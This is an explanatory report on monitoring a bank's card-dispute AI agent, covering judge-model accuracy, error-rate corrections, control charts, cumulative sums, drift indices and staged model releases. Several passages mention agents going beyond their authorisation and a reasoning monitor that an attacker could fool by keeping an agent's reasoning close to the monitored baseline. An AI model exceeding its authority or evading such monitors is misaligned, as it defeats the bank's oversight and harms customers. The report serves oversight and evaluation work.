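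Larger judge models are not necessarily more accurate. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 3,808 synthetic tasks in which agents had to choose software tools and use them in the right order. A program scored each attempt against a verified answer, and the researchers measured how closely the judges' scores agreed with the program's. On hard tasks where the judges did not see the answer, agreement was about 77% to 82% for most agents, whatever the judge's size. Combining all six judges did no better than using the best one, which suggests that they shared many of their mistakes. Seeing the answer reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement by 3.9 percentage points, apparently because it marked down valid sequences that differed from the one it was shown. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the program's scoring. A person who checked 120 records agreed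 with the program on 92.7% of scores overall but on only 82.5% for one of the four measures.

Judges did better in other tests. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge matched a human's scores on 96% of 941 decisions (kappa about 0.90). The judge worked from detailed criteria, and breaking each case into many specific decisions probably helped. However, all the decisions concerned one model's work on 50 tasks. Accuracy can also depend on which judge the bank uses and what it asks the judge to assess. *ParaAgent* (2026) tested two judges on the same 100 human-labelled trajectories. Both matched the human labels for quality 89% of the time, but for faithfulness one matched 83% of the time and the other 76%.

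Errors of this size matter if the bank uses a judge to choose between agents. A judge that misclassifies 10% to 15% of trajectories can change agents' rankings substantially, according to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which covers 931 trajectories. *BabelJudge* (2026) reports that judges commonly miss calls to nonexistent tools and wrong values in calls. Fixed rules can catch calls to nonexistent tools, and they can catch wrong values where the bank holds the correct ones.

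Jarmak cites earlier research which found that judges can also favour longer answers. This is a particular concern for the card-dispute agent, which might refund customers who write long, confident claims. A judge with a similar preference could approve both those refunds and the refusals of customers who write one line. The bank can test for this by giving the judge pairs of cases with the same facts but claims of different lengths.

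None of these experiments used a regulated institution's live cases, and few studies cover agents in continuing use. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) mapped 262 papers on validating agents and found only 14 mainly about how behaviour holds up over time. The bank therefore has to measure its judge on its own cases.

### Choosing cases for human review

Random sampling gives every case the same chance of review. The bank reviews a tenth of its cases, so each reviewed case represents ten, and the error rate in the sample is a direct estimate of the rate in the whole caseload. But at a 1% error rate, reviewers find an error in only about 2 of the 200 cases they check each day.

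Risk-weighted sampling takes more cases from groups where the bank expects more errors or greater harm. Suppose 200 of the day's 2,000 disputes involve contradictory evidence or signs of vulnerability, and the agent makes serious errors in 5.5% of them, compared with 0.5% of the other 1,800. That comes to 11 errors in the high-risk group and nine in the rest, or 1% of all cases. If reviewers read 100 cases from each group, they will find about six errors a day, compared with about two in a random sample of 200. But six errors in 200 cases is 3%, which would put the agent in the band for restriction even though its true rate is within tolerance.

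The bank has to weight the sample back to the real caseload. Each reviewed high-risk case represents two cases, because reviewers read 100 of 200, and each ordinary case represents 18. Over ten days, reviewers would expect to find 55 errors in the high-risk group and five in the ordinary group. The weighted total is 55 × 2 + 5 × 18 = 200 errors among 20,000 cases, which matches the true rate of 1%.

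In this example, the weighted sample estimates the overall rate about as precisely as a random one while finding three times as many errors. Estimates from a single day are erratic, though, because one error in an ordinary case represents 18 errors and adds 0.9 percentage points. The bank should therefore combine several days before comparing the result with its tolerance bands.

Weighting can't make up for a group that nobody reviews, such as cases that no rule flags. Every case therefore needs some chance of selection, and the bank has to record that chance when it draws the sample.

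### Correcting a judge's count

A judge model can score all 2,000 cases, but it also flags some sound ones, so its flag rate can overstate the error rate. Suppose 1% of cases contain serious errors, and the judge catches 90% of those and clears 97% of sound cases. It flags 18 of the day's 20 errors and 3% of the 1,980 sound cases, or about 59. That is 3.87% of all cases, and only about 23% of the flags are right. If the bank took 3.87% as the error rate, it would restrict an agent that was performing as agreed.

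The bank can recover the true rate if it knows how often the judge is wrong. The calculation uses four quantities:

- *p* is the true share of cases with a serious error.
- *q* is the share of cases that the judge flags.
- *Se*, the judge's sensitivity, is the share of serious errors that it flags.
- *Sp*, its specificity, is the share of sound cases that it clears.

The flagged cases consist of errors the judge caught and sound cases it wrongly flagged:

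q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in *p* gives:

q = p × (Se + Sp − 1) + 1 − Sp

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With the example's figures, *p* is (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0087/0.87, which is 1%.

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models and estimates their sensitivity and specificity from human-scored cases. The judge has to be better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. If it flags sound cases as often as faulty ones, *Se* + *Sp* equals 1 and the formula divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also rules out this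 case.

When errors are rare, the estimated error rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the judge in the example flagged 3.87% of cases but its true specificity were 98% rather than 97%, the error rate would be 2.1%. If the bank assumed 96%, the formula would return a negative rate. Sensitivity matters much less, since lowering it from 90% to 80% would raise the estimate only from 1% to 1.13%.

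Small sets of human-scored cases can't measure specificity this precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports on a judge of comparable quality that decided whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. It correctly labeled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 others, for a sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 97%. But with only 94 cases, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. The bank would need about 1,100 sound cases, or six days of random reviews, to measure specificity to within one percentage point. From those reviews alone, it could estimate the agent's error rate to within about 0.6 points, more precisely than with the corrected count.

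The judge is much more useful for finding individual errors. Reviewers could check its 77 daily flags in about 15 hours and find 18 of the 20 serious errors, whereas they would spend 40 hours on 200 random reviews and find about two. The bank could then refund most of the customers it had wrongly refused. The bank still needs the random reviews to discover what the judge misses.

The bank can also combine the reviewers' findings with the judge's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that PPI++ held up better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when judges were weak. PPI++ starts from the error rate the reviewers found and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose reviewers find three errors in 200 cases, a rate of 1.5%. If the judge flags 5.5% of those cases but only 3.87% of the whole caseload, the sample probably had a higher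 error rate than the caseload. PPI++ then lowers the estimate by a fraction of the difference, chosen to make the result as stable as possible. For this judge the fraction is about a fifth, which gives an error rate of about 1.2%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same across all the cases it covers. If the judge misses a larger share of wrongful refusals among short claims than among long ones, applying the same figures to both groups will understate the harm to customers who submit short claims. The bank would have to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each group it wants to compare.

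### When the judge changes

A new judge has a different sensitivity and specificity, so the old correction no longer applies. Suppose the bank upgrades to a judge that still catches 90% of errors but clears only 95% of sound cases. If the agent's error rate stays at 1%, the share of flagged cases rises from 3.87% to 5.85%. The old correction converts this to an error rate of 3.3%, so the bank restricts the agent even though its performance hasn't changed.

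The judge's verdicts can change even if the bank keeps the same model and instructions. Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on a newer version of the software that runs the model. The judge then flagged 23 of the 100 correct trajectories, down from 33, and the share it flagged for one type of fault fell by 54 percentage points. The bank should therefore record this software's version along with the judge's model and instructions.

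A change to the agent can also invalidate the correction, because the new agent may make errors that the judge detects less reliably. Fiedler measured how well one judge separated right from wrong answers to biology questions, using *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. The judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on another's. Correcting both models' results with the same *Se* and *Sp* could make the worse model appear better, with a confidence interval that made the wrong ranking look nearly certain.

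Before switching judges, the bank should run the old and new ones on the same recent human-scored cases, including enough serious errors to measure each judge's sensitivity. Jarmak suggests including more of the rare cases, since a random sample of 100 might contain only two clear defects, and missing one would halve the measured detection rate. The bank can then calculate a new correction and rescore some older cases with the new judge, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the judge for a change in the agent.

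## Detecting a decline over time

Random variation makes it hard to tell from daily scores whether an agent is getting worse. An agent with a constant 1% rate of serious errors will show none in a day's 200 reviewed cases about one day in seven, and four or more about as often. The bank needs a rule that ignores this variation but detects a rise to 3% within days.

### Change, decline and a poor start

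The bank can compare the card-dispute agent with both its baseline and the behaviour standard to tell a decline from other changes and from faults present since launch. The agent has declined if, for example, it makes more serious errors after a supplier replaces its model. If it starts reading the merchant's evidence before the customer's claim but reaches the same decisions, its behaviour has changed without getting worse. It might also have mishandled foreign-currency disputes since launch because the approval test contained hardly any.

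| Situation | Against the baseline | Against the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless change | Different | Acceptable |
| Decline | Worse | Unacceptable |
| Poor from the start | The same | Unacceptable |

A bank that compares the agent only with its baseline won't notice faults that were there from the start. Despite its title, *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes faults of this kind, not a decline from an earlier, better state. The researchers ran each task four times and counted how often agents went beyond what they were authorised to do. On tasks where an agent did so at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of runs on average.

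A bank that looks only for change can also misjudge how much a change matters. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), commercial monitoring tools commonly use the Population Stability Index to compare distributions. The index multiplies the change in each category's share by the logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then adds the results. If the agent used to refund 70% of disputes and now refunds 60%, the index is 0.044. Analysts often treat values below 0.1 as minor, but this change means 200 more refusals a day. The index can't show whether those refusals are correct, so the bank still needs scored cases.

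### A daily control chart

Walter Shewhart developed control charts in the 1920s to monitor factory production. A chart plots a measure over time against a limit that chance alone would rarely cross. For a share of cases, University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the upper limit as:

limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here *p* is the expected share, *n* is the number of cases, and the square root is the standard deviation (sigma) due to chance. With a 1% error rate and 200 cases, sigma is √(0.01 × 0.99/200), or 0.70 percentage points. The limit is therefore 3.11%, or 6.2 errors, so seven errors trigger an alarm.

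The binomial distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* errors as C(200, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(200 − *k*), where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from 200. Adding the probabilities for zero to six errors and subtracting the total from one gives the chance of an alarm on any day:

- At a true rate of 1%, the chance is 0.43%, which means a false alarm about every 233 days. The simpler Poisson approximation gives 221 days.
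- At a true rate of 3%, the chance is 39.4%, so the chart takes 1/0.394, or about 2.5 days, to detect the decline on average.

The behaviour standard restricts the agent at six errors, so its restriction band is already a control chart with a slightly lower limit. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would reach six errors about every 62 days, so the bank would wrongly restrict it about six times a year. An agent with a true rate of 3% would trigger a restriction after 1.8 days. Raising the limit to seven would avoid most of the false alarms and delay detection by less than a day.

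These calculations assume that errors occur independently, which may not be true when many disputes concern the same ticket seller. If every error came with a second one, an agent with a 1% error rate would reach seven errors about every 53 days. The bank should therefore check whether the errors behind an alarm share a cause. If they do, the cause may still need fixing, but the errors are weak evidence that the agent has become worse at other disputes.

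The choice of *p* also determines whether the chart can detect an agent that has performed poorly since launch. Morris's software can estimate *p* from the data or use a standard that the user supplies. If the agent has made serious errors in 3% of cases since launch and the bank estimates *p* from those cases, the chart will alarm only at 14 errors a day. The bank should set *p* to the 1% in its standard to check for breaches. It can run a second chart based on past performance to detect when a very good agent becomes merely acceptable.

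### A cumulative sum

A daily chart shows each day's result separately, so it can miss a run of moderately bad days. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, combines the evidence from successive days. E. S. Page described the method in 1954, and hospitals have since adopted it. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, for example, applies it to the share of newborn babies in poor condition five minutes after birth.

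The bank gives each reviewed case a score based on how much more likely its result is at the unacceptable rate than at the accepted rate. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* sets out the formula, which for rates of 3% and 1% gives:

- Each serious error adds ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.0986.
- Each sound case adds ln(0.97/0.99), or −0.0204.

If the total falls below zero, the bank resets it to zero so a long good period can't hide a later decline. The bank raises an alarm when the total reaches six.

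In the example below, the bank adds each day's cases to the total as a block, so a day with *k* errors changes the total by 1.0986*k* − 0.0204(200 − *k*).

| Day | Errors in 200 cases | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.84 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | 5 | +1.51 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 5 | +1.51 | 3.03 |
| 4 | 4 | +0.39 | 3.42 |
| 5 | 5 | +1.51 | 4.93 |
| 6 | 5 | +1.51 | 6.45 (alarm) |

The daily chart never triggers an alarm in this example, because no day reaches seven errors. But the last five days together have 24 errors in 1,000 cases, and an agent with a 1% error rate would be very unlikely to produce so many.

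To estimate how long an alarm takes, the bank first needs the average change per case. At a true rate of 1%, it is 0.01 × 1.0986 − 0.99 × 0.0204, or −0.00922. At 3%, it is 0.03 × 1.0986 − 0.97 × 0.0204, or +0.01316. Standard approximations for an alarm limit *h* then give the average number of cases before an alarm:

at 1%: (e^h − h − 1) / 0.00922

at 3%: (h + e^(−h) − 1) / 0.01316

With *h* = 6, the bank can expect a false alarm about every 43,000 cases, or 215 days at 200 cases a day. It can expect to detect a 3% rate after about 380 cases, or 1.9 days.

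These approximations treat the total as landing exactly on six, but an error usually pushes it past six. Siegmund's widely used approximation corrects for this overshoot by raising the limit in the formula. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) describes this correction for ordinary measurements. For the bank's scores, a similar correction adds about 0.37 to the limit, which raises the estimated time between false alarms to about 310 days and the estimated detection time to about 2.0 days. The table extends both calculations to smaller declines.

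| True error rate | Daily chart | Cumulative sum, simple | Cumulative sum, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (false alarm) | 233 days | 215 days | 310 days |
| 1.5% | 31 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 2% | 9.2 days | 5.7 days | 6.3 days |
| 3% | 2.5 days | 1.9 days | 2.0 days |

The cumulative sum has little advantage in detecting a 3% rate. Its figures assume that the bank updates the total after every case. Updating it at the end of each day would add about half a day, making the two methods about equally fast. A comparison by the statistical software company JMP shows the same pattern for ordinary measurements. With JMP's default settings, a cumulative sum detects a one-sigma shift in about 10 samples, compared with 44 for a Shewhart chart, but it loses its advantage above about 2.5 sigma. The bank's rise from 1% to 3% is above that threshold, at 2.8 sigma.

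The cumulative sum is better for small declines because it accumulates evidence. In an escalator maintenance example from *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025), an adaptive version raised an alarm by the 16th observation, while a Shewhart chart never detected the change. *Many Steps into One* (2026) cites proofs that no rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than the cumulative sum when the rates before and after the change are known.

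However, the bank won't know the new error rate in advance. The total tends to rise only when more than 1.82% of cases contain serious errors, so at 1.5% an alarm depends on a chance cluster of errors. A bank that considers 1.5% unacceptable should design the scores for that rate and accept slower detection of larger declines.

Staff may also find the total hard to interpret. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* found charts of proportions easier to read than cumulative sums. The bank could use the daily chart to show staff the actual error rate and the cumulative sum to catch smaller declines. Using both would produce more false alarms than using either alone.

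### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test limits false alarms only for a single planned test. At the 5% level, a sound agent has a one-in-20 chance of failing. If the bank tests a fresh sample every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If it instead retests all the cases collected so far each day, the chance rises more slowly because the samples overlap, but it still rises with each test.

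In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested the common practice of comparing a judge model's recent scores with human labels after every new observation, using a 5% significance test on a rolling window. This procedure raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. When the judge did change, 16 of the procedure's 60 alarms came before the change.

Sequential tests let the bank look after every case without raising the chance of a false alarm above a chosen limit. One way to build such a test is to imagine a bettor who starts with £1 and bets that the agent's error rate is above 1%. Each serious error multiplies her money by 3, and each sound case multiplies it by 0.97/0.99. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is:

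0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1

The bet is therefore fair, so on average she neither gains nor loses money. Her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20, by Ville's inequality (1939). The bank can therefore raise an alarm when she reaches £20 and keep the chance of a false alarm within 5%, however often it checks.

This test uses the same evidence as the cumulative sum, because the bettor's multipliers are the case scores before taking logarithms. But it has no reset, so she loses most of her money while the agent performs well. If the agent's error rate stays at 1% for 30 days and then rises to 3%, she will need about 22 days to reach £20. With a reset, the bank detects the decline in about two days, but a false alarm will come eventually. False alarms average 215 days apart on the simpler approximation, which means about a 13% chance of one in any 30 days.

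E-detectors combine fair bets with restarts. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) applies this approach to text, where classical methods work poorly because they usually require knowing how the data behaved before the change. The bank can avoid that problem when it counts serious errors, because the standard supplies the 1% figure, but it has no equivalent figure for the wording of normal letters.

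Operators can also use fair bets to monitor a single case while the agent works on it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method that scores each step and compares how likely the scores are in failed and successful trajectories. Estimating a lower alarm limit from past cases catches more failures, but the false-alarm guarantee then holds only with high probability.

### When the caseload gets harder

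A change in the cases may trigger an alarm even if the agent has not changed. Suppose a tenth of disputes are hard, and the agent makes serious errors in 5.5% of those and 0.5% of the rest, for an overall rate of 1%. If a ticket seller then goes out of business and hard disputes grow to half of the caseload, the overall rate rises to 3% (0.5 × 5.5% + 0.5 × 0.5%), although the agent handles each kind of dispute as well as before.

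Easier work can hide a decline in the same way. If the agent's error rates double to 11% on hard disputes and 1% on the rest, but hard disputes shrink to 1% of the caseload, the overall rate is only 1.1%. Jarmak similarly notes that a higher test score may come from easier tasks rather than a better system.

Monitoring surgeons' results presents the same problem. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* explains that an ordinary cumulative sum chart may signal a change in the mix of patients rather than in the quality of surgery. Steiner and colleagues developed a version that adjusts for each patient's preoperative risk.

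The simplest remedy is to stratify cases, which means sorting them into groups of similar difficulty and measuring each group separately. In the ticket-seller example, the bank would find that neither group's rate had changed. It could then apply the current group rates to the original mix of cases, which gives 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%, the same as before.

A risk-adjusted cumulative sum uses the same information case by case. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes software that can estimate each patient's risk from a model and look for a doubling of the odds of failure. If the bank used this design, a sound decision would lower the total by 0.054 on a hard dispute and by 0.005 on an ordinary one. An error would raise the total slightly less on a hard dispute than on an ordinary one, because the bank expects more errors on hard disputes.

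Monitoring each group separately also detects declines that are hard to see in the overall rate. Suppose disputes fall into five equal groups and the error rate rises from 1% to 3% in one of them. The overall rate rises only to 1.4%, and a single cumulative sum would take about a month to detect the change. A separate sum for the affected group would take about ten days, even with only 40 reviewed cases a day. Together, five such sums cause no more false alarms than one covering every case, because each receives a fifth of the cases. In Li's partly synthetic tests, a monitor that combined all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while one that tracked topics separately did.

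Stratifying works only if the groups capture what makes cases hard. The bank might group disputes by amount and merchant when the real change is that more customers send photographs instead of receipts. A replay set, a fixed collection of test cases that the bank reruns at intervals, avoids this problem because its cases never change.

| Live error rate | Replay results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
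| Higher | Unchanged | Harder cases, a kind of case missing from the set, or a fault in a live tool |
| Higher | Worse | The agent has changed |
| Unchanged | Worse | The agent has changed, but easier cases are hiding it |

Each run should use the saved copies of the records that the agent originally read. However, these copies won't reveal new faults in the live data. For example, if the live transaction system starts reporting times in the wrong time zone, the agent will make mistakes on real disputes that don't appear in the replay results.

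The agent's inconsistency can also look like a change. An agent that refunds the £30 taxi claim in seven of ten runs may pass one week and fail the next. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) recommends measuring this ordinary variation before trying to reduce it. The bank can run each replay case several times at approval to measure the variation, then look for changes in how often the agent passes.

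Finding the source of a change may matter legally. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the EU AI Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts untraceably. It also notes that the boundary between adaptation the provider anticipated and a "substantial modification" of the system is unsettled. This is the researchers' interpretation rather than official guidance, but it gives banks another reason to keep records that link a change in behaviour to a cause.

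### Late outcomes and rare severe events

The bank learns of some errors only when a customer complains, perhaps weeks after the decision. If it plots complaints by the day they arrive, it may attribute last month's errors to the agent's performance this week. It should link each complaint to the date of the decision, and compare groups of decisions at the same age. Otherwise, last week's refusals can look better than last month's only because customers have had less time to complain about them.

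Waiting for every outcome makes detection slow. Hospital charts often count deaths within a fixed period after surgery, such as 30 days, so a patient doesn't count as a success until the period ends. A card-dispute agent would settle 60,000 cases in 30 days. Continuous-time charts, such as the one in *CGR-CUSUM* (2022), count each failure as it happens and compare the number of failures so far with the number expected by then.

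The bank could apply the same idea to complaints. Suppose it refuses 4,200 disputes a week, and 1% of refused customers normally complain within seven days. It would expect 42 early complaints about each week's refusals. If it received 80, it could investigate without waiting for later complaints. It should also investigate if the number fell to 15, because customers may have stopped receiving instructions for contesting a refusal.

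Rare, severe events need a different approach because too many would happen before a rate chart raised an alarm. Suppose the agent sends a refund to a stranger in one of every 20,000 cases, or once every ten days, and the rate triples. A cumulative sum with the same alarm limit would take about 39 days to detect the increase even if the bank checked every case, and by then about 12 strangers would have received money. With a random 10% sample, detection would take more than a year. The standard therefore requires the agent to be stopped after a single event.

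Near misses can give an earlier warning. Suppose the pre-execution check normally blocks two attempts a day to pay the wrong account, and the number rises to six. A cumulative sum of blocked attempts would raise an alarm in about two days, possibly before a payment to the wrong account got through. This works only for events that the check can recognise.

### Rath's Agent Stability Index

Some researchers propose monitoring the agent's behaviour directly instead of waiting for errors. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures into an Agent Stability Index, where 1 means perfect stability. The measures are divided into four groups of three, and each group has its own weight.

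| Group | Weight | What the measures cover |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers, reasoning steps, and how well confidence matches accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agent uses, in what order and with what details |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement, handovers and keeping to assigned roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of output, new kinds of error and human interventions |

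The first 20 interactions form the baseline. The index then covers a rolling window of 50 interactions, and Rath counts a system as drifting if the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

All of the paper's results come from Rath's simulation of 847 workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance. Half of the systems showed "detectable" drift, defined as an index below 0.85, within 73 interactions. Task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones, and human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task. These figures reflect the simulation's assumptions and are not estimates of how often real agents decline. The paper's limitations section could mislead readers about this because it mentions data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation windows of up to 18 months.

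Some of the findings also depend on how Rath built the index. Human intervention is one of the 12 measures, so systems that Rath selected for their low scores would tend to need more intervention. The median onset of drift was at interaction 73, and the first 50-interaction window after the 20-interaction baseline ends at interaction 70. The simulated systems may therefore have been unstable almost from the start, or the short baseline may have been too noisy to represent normal behaviour.

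The weights create a more serious problem for a bank. If every tool-use measure fell from 1 to 0 while the others stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which isn't low enough to trigger an alarm. The index might barely move if the card-dispute agent started reading salary histories in every case. An agent that wrongly refuses the same customers every day could also score close to 1. The individual measures are more useful than the total, particularly changes in tool use, which can direct reviewers to unusual cases.

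The index also isn't well suited to a card-dispute agent that works alone and starts each case afresh. Rath attributes drift partly to old material building up in an agent's working memory over hundreds of interactions, and this agent would avoid most of that build-up. Three of the measures wouldn't apply because it works alone.

### The Recursive Governance monitor

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose monitoring an agent's written reasoning. They are concerned that a credit agent could keep approving 73% of applications while its reasons changed in ways that someone could exploit, and that a monitor counting only approvals would not detect the change.

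Their method, published in July, has four steps:

1. Another model converts each written chain of reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The average vector of reasoning from approved test cases becomes the "Golden Path". The highest-risk agents need at least 500 cases, and staff must check at least 10% of them.
3. The monitor averages the vectors from the latest 100 live cases and calculates the distance from the Golden Path as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages.
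4. A distance above the threshold leads to human review. A distance of more than 1.5 times the threshold, or a smaller excess that lasts too long, takes the agent out of service.

To set the threshold, Narayanan and Nagaraj repeatedly draw one sample of 500 cases and another of 100 from the approved set and measure how far apart their averages fall by chance. The sample sizes matter because an average of 100 cases varies more than an average of 500. When they instead split the approved set into equal halves, the threshold flagged about 90% of unchanged high-risk agents. A bank that calibrates a monitor on more cases than it will use in operation risks similar false alarms.

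Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the monitor in a simulation with 17 invented agents, using artificially generated vectors and no language model. They shifted the vectors of seven agents, and the monitor flagged all seven and none of the other ten. But the shifts were large, putting these agents at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, so the result doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a subtle change. The lack of false alarms is also weak evidence, because at the chosen false-alarm rates of 1% to 10% per agent, a single run had about a 55% chance of producing none.

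Averaging the vectors could hide a fault that affects only some customers. If the agent's reasoning changed in a tenth of cases, the average would move about a tenth as far as if it had changed in all of them. Because the distance measure grows with the square of a small angle, the measured increase would be only about a hundredth as large. Even the simulation's strongest shift would probably go unnoticed. A harder caseload could instead cause a false alarm, since hundreds of disputes about cancelled concerts would change what the agent wrote about without making its decisions worse.

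The monitor also produces more false alarms the more often it checks. Its false-alarm rate for the highest-risk agents is 5% for each window of 100 cases. The card-dispute agent fills 20 such windows a day, so the bank could expect about one false alarm a day. The bank could check less often or use a sequential test, but it would have to recalibrate the threshold.

Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, and they treat a change in the reasoning as grounds for review rather than proof of a fault. They also warn that an attacker who knew the Golden Path could manipulate the agent while keeping its reasoning close to that path. A bank could reasonably use the monitor to choose extra cases for reviewers, but the evidence doesn't support taking an agent out of service based on the monitor's output alone.

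### Measurements on agents in use

Limited searches found no published record of a regulated institution tracking a deployed agent's error rate over time. The nearest evidence is about general-purpose assistants. *The Dice Roll Method* cites research by Chen and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's accuracy and style changed between dates while the version name stayed the same. This supports continued checking, but it concerns a model answering questions rather than an agent handling cases.

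*Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026) uses conversations from ordinary use of deployed assistants, but they all belong to one of its authors. They are also private, so other researchers can't check the measurements against the original text.

Detection methods may not transfer easily from one agent to another. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies cumulative sums to technical signals from an agent during a single run, so that the agent can return to an earlier point before giving a wrong answer. The researchers had to recalibrate the monitor for every deployment. A bank that copied another institution's alarm limits could therefore get far more false alarms or far fewer warnings than it expected.

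The bank can test its alarm limits on past reviews, but a few months of data is too little to confirm a false-alarm rate of one in 230 days. To get a longer history, it can draw past days at random, join them together and run the detector on the result. It should draw whole days rather than single cases, because shuffling the cases would break up clusters such as the ticket-seller disputes and make false alarms look rarer than they are. If clusters last several days, it should draw blocks of consecutive days.

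## Testing again after a change

A bank learns of many changes to its agent in advance, because its own staff make them or a supplier gives notice. It can then test the changed agent before customers deal with it, instead of waiting for a control chart to show more errors. Before testing, it has to work out how much of its earlier evidence still applies.

### Which evidence each change undoes

The table covers six kinds of change to the card-dispute agent. The validation team consists of staff who neither build nor run the agent, and nobody approves their own changes.

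| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | Tests to repeat | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Nearly all of it | The full staged release described below, and the judge model's accuracy | Head of disputes and the validation team |
| Edited instructions | Decisions and letters | Replay set and letter checks, then a day of parallel running | Head of disputes |
| New tool or data source | What the agent reads and how it acts | Replay set, deliberate attacks, and cases where the tool returns wrong data | Data protection officer and head of disputes |
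| Accumulated memory | Consistency between similar cases | Replay set with and without the memory | Head of disputes, monthly |
| Wider authority | Error rates outside the old limits | Staff review of the agent's proposals in the new range | Risk committee |
| New customer group | Error rates for people unlike earlier customers | New replay cases and a separate count for the group | Heads of disputes and customer care |

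Suppose the bank wants to raise the refund limit from £200 to £500. All its evidence about unsupervised refunds comes from smaller sums, but the agent already proposes decisions on larger ones and sends them to staff. If 60 disputes a day fall in the new range, staff can check 300 proposals in five days, and finding no errors would support an error rate below 1% in that range. A bank that starts accepting claims in Polish has no record of the agent's proposals on such claims and must build one.

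An agent's memory can change its behaviour without a new release to prompt testing. The card-dispute agent starts each case afresh, but the bank might let it keep notes on merchants. Three months later, it could be discounting one merchant's evidence because of a single bad week. Mirto and colleagues list memory among the causes of drift and call for fresh evidence after deployment. The bank could save a copy of the memory each month and run the replay set with the current copy, the last approved copy and no memory. If the current copy does worse, the bank could restore the approved one.

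Some changes are made outside the agent. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, lists changes to safety filters and human oversight among those that can alter a system's risk. If the bank relaxes a rule in its pre-execution check, more of the agent's mistakes reach customers even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

Repeating every test after every edit would be expensive. The European Commission's guide to product rules, which Schnurr cites, lets manufacturers skip tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. It is hard to know which aspects of an agent a change will affect. The edit that removed reasons from refusal letters was supposed to affect only their length. The bank should therefore rerun the whole replay set after any change, since that costs little, and save human scoring for the areas most likely to be affected.

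Changing one system can also affect another that relies on it. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's vendor recalibrates it, making it more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarms may then become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. The card-dispute agent has the same weakness if it relies on a separate fraud score.

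### Releasing a new model in stages

Suppose the bank wants to replace the model behind the card-dispute agent. Limited searches found no regulated institution that has published a plan for such a replacement, so the figures here are illustrative. The head of disputes approves each step after the validation team checks the results.

| Stage | Cases | Evidence needed to continue | Condition for going back |
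|---|---|---|---|
| Replay set | 500 saved cases, four runs each | No prohibited action and no type of case handled worse | Either of these occurs |
| Parallel running | All cases for five days, without effect | No more serious errors than the old model makes | More serious errors, or wider reading of records |
| Small live share | 100 random cases a day for ten days, all reviewed | No alarm from a cumulative sum | An alarm, or one refund to a stranger |
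| Full service | All cases, 200 reviewed daily | 30 days within the tolerance bands | The restriction band, or one refund to a stranger |

#### Replay set

FINOS warns that regression testing (rerunning old tests to check that a change broke nothing) is unreliable because models' answers vary. An agent that handles a case correctly 90% of the time has a 34% chance of failing at least once in four runs, so one failure is weak evidence of a fault. Its chance of failing all four runs is one in 10,000.

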